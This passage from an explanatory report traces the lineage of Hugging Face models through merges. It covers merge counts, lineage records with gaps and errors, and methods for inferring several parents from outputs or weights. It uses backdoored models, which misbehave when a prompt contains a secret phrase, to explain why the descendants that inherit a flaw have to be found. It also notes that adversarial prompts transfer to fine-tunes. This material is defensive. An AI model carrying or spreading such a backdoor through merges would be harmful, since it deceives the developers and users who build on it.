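Wei and colleagues used recorded parents instead. Their network, from February 2026, contains 14,455 merges among 653,042 derived models, or 2.2 per cent. It also covers vision and audio models, and about 60 per cent of its derived models are adapters or quantised copies. Merges make up 5.6 per cent of merges and full fine-tunes combined. The two studies count such different things that comparing them can't show whether merging became more common between 2025 and 2026.

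Quantised copies also make the whole network look more like a forest. Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.4 per cent of these copies have no descendants, so nearly every one adds one model and one link without creating a loop. The next table applies the counting rule to Wei and colleagues' network.

| Part of the network | Models | Links | Links in a forest | Links that close loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
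| Largest component | 299,490 | 324,020 | 299,489 | 24,531 |
| The other 29,361 components | 385,649 | 358,765 | 356,288 | 2,477 |
| Total | 685,139 | 682,785 | 655,777 | 27,008 |

The largest component contains 44 per cent of the models but 91 per cent of the loops. Loops account for 7.6 per cent of its links, compared with 0.7 per cent elsewhere. Most small families are therefore almost perfect trees, while the largest component is a network. The single component that Laufer and colleagues imagined had not formed by February 2026, since more than half of the models were still outside the largest one. Hugging Face has continued to grow, and *Spanner* (2026) gives 3,265,679 models on 23 November, about 28 per cent more than when Wei and colleagues collected their data.

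A merged model can also be a parent of another merge, so loops in the lineage may build on earlier loops. Hu and colleagues trace a line that begins with CatPPT-base, a merge of neural-chat-7b-v3-3 and openchat-3.5-1210. A developer then merged CatPPT-base with Marcoroni-7B-v3 to make CatMacaroni-Slerp. A tree that kept only one parent at each step would omit one of the two parents of each merge.

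### Whether merges join different families

Merging by weight arithmetic should mostly create loops within model families, because simply averaging the weights of separately trained models usually fails. Crisostomi describes merging fine-tunes of the same base model as by far the most widely adopted approach in the open-source community.

The counts are consistent with this. If 653,042 of the 685,139 models in the network have a recorded parent, the remaining 32,097 are roots. (Wei and colleagues report 61,386 "base models", but that figure seems to include derived models that others have built on.) The network has 29,362 components, so 2,735 links join families that would otherwise be separate, about a tenth of the number that close loops. Together, these two kinds of link account for 29,743 parents beyond each model's first. If all of these belong to the 14,455 merges, a merge has about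 three parents on average.

The split between the two kinds of link gives only a rough estimate of how many merges cross families. Once one merge has joined two families, every later merge between them closes a loop, so some of the 27,008 loops may also come from merges across families. The split could also overcount these merges, because some of the roots are probably fine-tunes whose own parent nobody recorded, and a merge that appears to join two families may have parents from the same one. Nobody appears to have counted directly how many merges combine different base models.

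The largest component contains separate families, including those of Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5. Ordinary weight averaging can't have joined these, because their architectures differ. They could instead have been joined by merges like NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B, which Wei and colleagues use as an illustration. Its parents include an image encoder from Google and a Qwen language model. Its developers connected the two as separate parts, without averaging their weights, so that the language model could work with images.

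Such a combination is a reticulation in the graph but not the kind of merge discussed so far. Its closest biological parallel is the origin of mitochondria, in which a bacterium came to live inside another cell and remained a distinct part of it. If many links between families are of this kind, the size of the largest component is a poor measure of how far traits can spread by merging. A path may connect a GPT-2 fine-tune to a Qwen fine-tune even though no one can average their weights.

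The lineages of models merged by weight arithmetic are therefore best described as a forest of base-model families, with many loops inside the larger ones. A merge of two fine-tunes of Mistral-7B still descends from Mistral-7B, whichever fine-tune contributed more. The base thus plays much the same role as the core genes in biology or the core traditions in Boyd's second case. A tree can show which base a model came from, but showing which fine-tunes contributed to the model requires a network.

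The definition of a family also affects the answer. The graphs usually treat different sizes of the same Qwen release as unrelated, because the developer trains each one separately, and the graphs don't link Qwen2 to Qwen3. Wei and colleagues count four kinds of derivation but leave out training on another model's outputs, which can pass a skill between families without copying any weights.

### Missing and mistaken records

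All of these graphs depend on what developers choose to report. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, developers can list one or more base models in a field that can also indicate a merge. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that this field is optional and that nobody verifies it. Wei and colleagues found usable derivation records for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29 per cent. Developers trained some of the rest from scratch, but many are probably fine-tunes. The records have large gaps even for popular models. Horwitz and colleagues report that MobileNet, an image-recognition model with over 70 million monthly downloads, had only five documented fine-tunes.

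A recorded parent may also be impossible to trace. Ajibode and colleagues found text identifying a starting model for 93 per cent of their language models, but it was often the name of a temporary folder on the developer's computer. They could match only 150,951 parent–child pairs to public models in their data. Deleted models also leave gaps in the lineage. Of the 33,870 root models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612 were no longer on the site, and the deletion of one image generator had left 3,038 broken references.

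Missing links make the population look more tree-like and more fragmented than it is, because each one either hides a loop or splits a component. If the developer of a merge names only one parent, the merge looks like an ordinary fine-tune. Wrong links can have the opposite effect, as when a developer who fine-tunes an assistant lists both the assistant and the pretrained model behind it, which creates a loop without a merge. The model's Hugging Face page may then present it as a merge, as a Hugging Face employee noted in the title of a suggested edit, *2 base models = a nice merge UI on the model page*.

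The gaps are larger for fine-tuned models than for merges. Horwitz and colleagues note that people make many merges with a few popular programs, which typically write the parents' names into the model's documentation. Ajibode and colleagues used software to predict the missing labels and concluded that developers substantially under-report fine-tuning. Merges are therefore probably a smaller share of all derived models than of those with good records, even though there must be more merges than are recorded. Researchers can sometimes identify an unrecorded parent from a model's weights, which would improve estimates of both the share and the total.

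## Tracing a trait to its source when a model has several parents

If someone discovers a flaw in a published model, other developers need to know which models may have inherited it. The flaw might be a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase. Merging makes the affected models harder to find, because a merged model can inherit the flaw from any of its parents and its records may list only one.

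### Paths that a single-parent record leaves out

Suppose a base model O has three fine-tunes, A, B and C. One developer merges A and B equally to make M, and another merges M and C equally to make N. The lineage graph has seven arrows:

- O → A, O → B and O → C
- A → M and B → M
- M → N and C → N

A flaw in A can reach M directly and N through M. If a database keeps only one parent per model, and lists B for M and C for N, it omits the arrows A → M and M → N. A search for A's descendants then finds neither M nor N.

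Research data can have the same gap. Ajibode and colleagues kept only the most downloaded parent of each merge to avoid counting a merge with several parents more than once. This is sensible for counting, but it would leave out A whenever B had more downloads.

Tracing a trait also requires knowing which of two related models descends from the other, because a model's weaknesses pass to its descendants and not back to its ancestors. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and cites research in which adversarial prompts designed against a pretrained model worked better on its fine-tunes than prompts designed against unrelated models did.

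Biologists sometimes label each arrow into a reticulation with an inheritance proportion. *Who Should Have a Place on the Ark?* (2025), a work on measuring biodiversity, does this. In the example, all four arrows into M and N have a proportion of 0.5. Multiplying along the path from A to N gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so N contains a quarter of A's weight changes.

The merges of misaligned adapters showed that behaviour doesn't shrink in proportion to the weights, so N doesn't necessarily have a quarter of the flaw. Descent from A shows only that M and N could have the flaw, and someone still has to test both. Even if M passes, its descendants need testing, because M contains half of A's change and a developer who adds M's task vector with a coefficient of 2 restores that change to full size.

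### The four-point test

When the records are incomplete, researchers have to infer ancestry from the models themselves. Many methods measure how much each pair of models differs and then fit a tree to these distances. The four-point test checks whether any tree can fit them exactly.

Suppose O is at (0, 0), A at (1, 0), B at (0, 1) and M at (0.5, 0.5). The test works best here with squared distances. Fine-tunes of one base usually change its weights in nearly perpendicular directions, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths of perpendicular steps add up to the squared distance between the ends of the path. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of only 0.023 between such changes in 16 families of language models.

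Four models can be split into two pairs in three ways. For each split, we add the squared distances within the two pairs. In a tree, the two largest sums must be equal, because both count the tree's middle branch twice and the smallest sum leaves it out. The table compares M with D, an ordinary fine-tune of A that moves one unit in a new direction.

| Pairs | Sum when the fourth model is M | Sum when the fourth model is D |
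|---|---|---|
| O with A, B with the fourth model | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| O with B, A with the fourth model | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A with B, O with the fourth model | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

D passes because its two largest sums are both 4. M fails because its largest sum is 2.5 and the next is 1.5.

The size of the gap depends on the merge coefficients. If A and B have perpendicular task vectors of length 1, and M adds them with coefficients a and b, the three sums are

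2 + a² + b² − 2b

2 + a² + b² − 2a

2 + a² + b²

The gap between the two largest sums is therefore twice the smaller coefficient. With coefficients of 1 and 0.2, the gap is only 0.4, so a parent that contributed little is harder to detect in noisy data. Training M further doesn't hide the merge if the new changes are perpendicular to the old ones, because the new changes add the same amount to all three sums.

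A model can fail the test without being a merge. If a developer fine-tunes O on a mixture of A's and B's training data, O may also end up near (0.5, 0.5). A merge can also pass if the comparison leaves out one of its parents. For O, A, C and M, the sums are 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, which fit a tree perfectly.

### How trees and networks represent the conflict

Neighbour joining, which Naruya Saitou and Masatoshi Nei introduced in 1987, builds a tree from any table of distances, even when no tree fits them exactly. At each step it joins two items that are close to each other and far from the rest. With four models, it divides them into the two pairs whose within-pair distances have the smallest sum.

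A and B are tied as partners for M, so the program joins M to one of them arbitrarily. If it joins M to A, the finished tree puts M at a distance of 0.75 from B instead of the true 0.5, and gives M's own branch an impossible length of −0.25. When the coefficients are unequal, the program joins M to the parent that contributed more. In both cases, the tree places M beside one parent and doesn't show that the other contributed directly.

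Phylogenetic networks can show both relationships. In a 2006 review, Daniel Huson and David Bryant distinguished split networks, which display conflicts in the data, from reticulate networks, which represent events. A split divides the models into two groups. *Stochastic models in phylogenetic comparative methods* (2024) explains that each branch of a tree corresponds to one split, whereas a network can draw one split as several edges.

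The distances for M support two splits equally, one that groups M with A and one that groups M with B. No tree can include both. A split network represents each split as a pair of parallel lines, and the two pairs form a box. If M adds both task vectors at full strength, it lies at (1, 1), and the box is a square with one model at each corner and O opposite M. Since the corners are all alike, we can't tell from the distances alone which of the four models is the merge.

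A reticulate network shows the merge events themselves, with arrows from A and B into M. Its reticulation number, defined in *Bounding the number of reticulation events for displaying multiple trees* (2024), counts every parent beyond each model's first. The graph that ends in N has a reticulation number of 2. Biologists usually prefer the network with the fewest reticulations, but applying this preference to models could lead researchers to underestimate how often developers merge them.

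### Inferring ancestry from outputs

Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compare models by how they continue the same prompts. They treat each prompt as a gene and each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as a variant of that gene. They ask every model to continue 128 prompts 32 times each, then calculate

similarity = Σ(P₁ × P₂) / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

distance = −log(similarity)

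P₁ and P₂ are how often the first and second models give each continuation, and the sums cover all prompts and continuations. Suppose the first model continues the only prompt with "the" half the time and "a" half the time, while the second always chooses "the". The similarity is 0.5 / √(0.5 × 1) = 0.71, and the distance is 0.35.

Neighbour joining then produces a tree. The tree for five fine-tunes from the Mistral family matched the known one when the prompts came from mathematical texts. With code prompts, the branches were right but the root was misplaced. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, PhyloLM mostly grouped families together, though it also put OPT, Pythia and one Falcon model close together. These models were trained separately on similar data, so similar outputs don't prove descent. The method also places every model at the tip of a branch, even one that is the ancestor of others.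 It can't assign a model two parents, and Yax and colleagues leave merging to later work.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compared models by their whole answers. They gave each of 305 models 600 prompts, used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compressed each model's combined lists into a short vector. They then built a tree of the models by neighbour joining.

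They also trained a classifier to tell 83 documented pairs of related models from 83 random pairs. It was right for 92 to 93 per cent of the test pairs, compared with 74 per cent for a classifier that used PhyloLM's distances. Prompts made of random words worked just as well as real ones, at 95 per cent. However, telling relatives from random pairs is fairly easy, and each test set had only about 33 pairs. The classifier might correctly link M to both A and B, but it would not show whether they were M's parents, siblings or descendants.

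Ogawa and colleagues also infer direction, using the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and a model's descendants keep part of that increase. In 25 small trees the researchers built, their main method identified the correct parent 74 per cent of the time with the actual training examples and 56 per cent with similar examples the models had not seen. Guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time in most of these trees.

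The method allows only one parent per model, so the researchers exclude merges. If a merge of models A and B kept what both had learned, it would probably look like A fine-tuned on B's data, or B fine-tuned on A's.

### Inferring ancestry from weights

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) presents MoTHer, a method that links models whose weights are close together. To infer which of two linked models is the parent, it uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights include. Kurtosis tends to rise during pretraining and fall during fine-tuning. An algorithm then finds the directed tree that best fits the distances between models and the inferred directions.

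The researchers tested MoTHer on sets of 105 image models they had trained. It correctly placed all the links for adapters of varying rank (a measure of size), 96 per cent for adapters of a single rank and 94 per cent for full fine-tunes. For a mixture of adapters and full fine-tunes, the paper gives two figures, 83 and 90 per cent. MoTHer assigns one parent to each model, but the researchers also describe a preliminary experiment on finding both parents of a merge.

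An averaged model is a problem for this approach because it lies between its parents, where one would expect a common ancestor. In the example, M is nearer to O, A and B than they are to each other. The tree with the smallest total distance therefore has M at its centre, and M becomes the parent of A and B unless the direction score prevents it.

*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm for filling gaps in the Model Atlas that avoids this by processing models in order of upload. A model can then descend only from earlier ones, which was true of 99.73 per cent of more than 400,000 documented links. The algorithm also has rules for common patterns, such as not allowing exact duplicates or quantised copies to have descendants. When a developer appears to have uploaded many variants of one model, it links each new variant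 to the oldest of its close relatives.

The researchers compared this algorithm with MoTHer on three real families from Hugging Face. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Family | Atlas algorithm | MoTHer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.9 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 80.4 | 19.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 85.1 | 50.5 |

MoTHer did much worse here than on its own test models, so results from carefully made collections are a poor guide to performance on public ones. The Atlas algorithm can give a merge several parents only if the developer has already listed them; otherwise it predicts one. O, A and B are equally close to M, so the rule that favours the oldest relative might choose O and leave out both real parents.

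Li and colleagues use a third model, a witness, to decide which of two models came first. For each candidate, they measure the cosine between the direction to the other candidate and the direction to the witness. They choose the candidate with the lower cosine as the parent. With B as the witness, the cosine is 0 at O and 0.71 at A, so the method correctly picks O as the parent of A. On 176 real language models, it gave the right direction in 95.3 per cent of decisions. They also identified the base in 15 or all 16 of the families, depending on how they measured overlap, whereas MoTHer found it in three.

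They also tested merges of two fine-tunes from one family. With one witness, the method placed the base above the merge 96 to 97 per cent of the time, but it did not identify the contributing models. It may be harder to tell which model is the parent when comparing a merge with one of its real parents. For A and M, with O as the witness, the cosine is 0.71 at A and 0 at M, so the rule would wrongly make M the parent of A.

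### Estimating each parent's share

The tool modelDNA, from Bin Adil and Aamir, can list several parents for a model and estimate how much each contributed. It reads a sample of weights from the same positions in every model, about 100 to 300 megabytes for a 15-gigabyte model. Merging combines the parents weight by weight, so the sample from a merged model contains the parents in approximately the same proportions as the whole model.

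The tool then finds the shares, adding up to one, that best reproduce the merge. It subtracts the base from every model before fitting them. Without this step the parents would be almost identical, and small errors could change the estimated shares completely. In the example, the tool would solve

(0.5, 0.5) = a × (1, 0) + b × (0, 1)

which gives a share of 0.5 for each parent and none for the base.

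Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on two merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp combines its parent models in different proportions in different layers, and the tool's estimates for its attention layers had a correlation of 0.999 with the published values. Monarch-7B merges three models using DARE and TIES, with published weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

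Despite these accurate shares, the tool labelled Monarch-7B "ambiguous". It reports a merge only if a mixture reduces the unexplained difference by at least 30 per cent compared with the best single parent. The reduction for Monarch-7B was 22 per cent, partly because DARE's random dropping adds noise. Lowering the threshold would cause false alarms, since an ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25 per cent by chance.

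The estimates also depend on which candidate parents the user lists. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B, and the tool correctly gave Monarch-7B the entire share when it was on the list. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, the tool gave one of them a share of 0.44, a figure that was not part of any recipe. The tool's automatic scan can't reliably find missing candidates, because it flags only merges between families, which are probably a minority.

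Even a complete list of parents may not reveal the order of the merges. If C is perpendicular to A and B, N is at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). A developer could have produced the same weights by merging M and C equally, or by merging A, B and C directly with coefficients of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The difference matters for credit and licensing, but a flaw in A could have reached N either way.

Routing keeps the specialists separate, and *RouteMark* (2025) identifies each one by how strongly the combined model uses it on different tasks. The paper reports that this works reliably even after someone has fine-tuned, replaced or rearranged some of the specialists. The method doesn't help with M, because averaging has left no separate specialists to identify.

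### Influences that leave no trace in the weights

A flaw can also pass from one model to another through training data, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no comparison of weights can detect this. Comparing outputs might show a resemblance, but shared training data could produce the same resemblance.

Documents can fill part of this gap. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) uses public documentation to reconstruct what went into seven recent open models, including steps in which other models judged or helped produce the training data. The combined graph has 2,526 nodes and 9,112 links. One model, Olmo 3 Instruct, has 409 recorded ancestors, some eight steps away. More than one type of source supports about a third of the links. Such a graph can include influences that no weight comparison would find, but only if someone has documented them.
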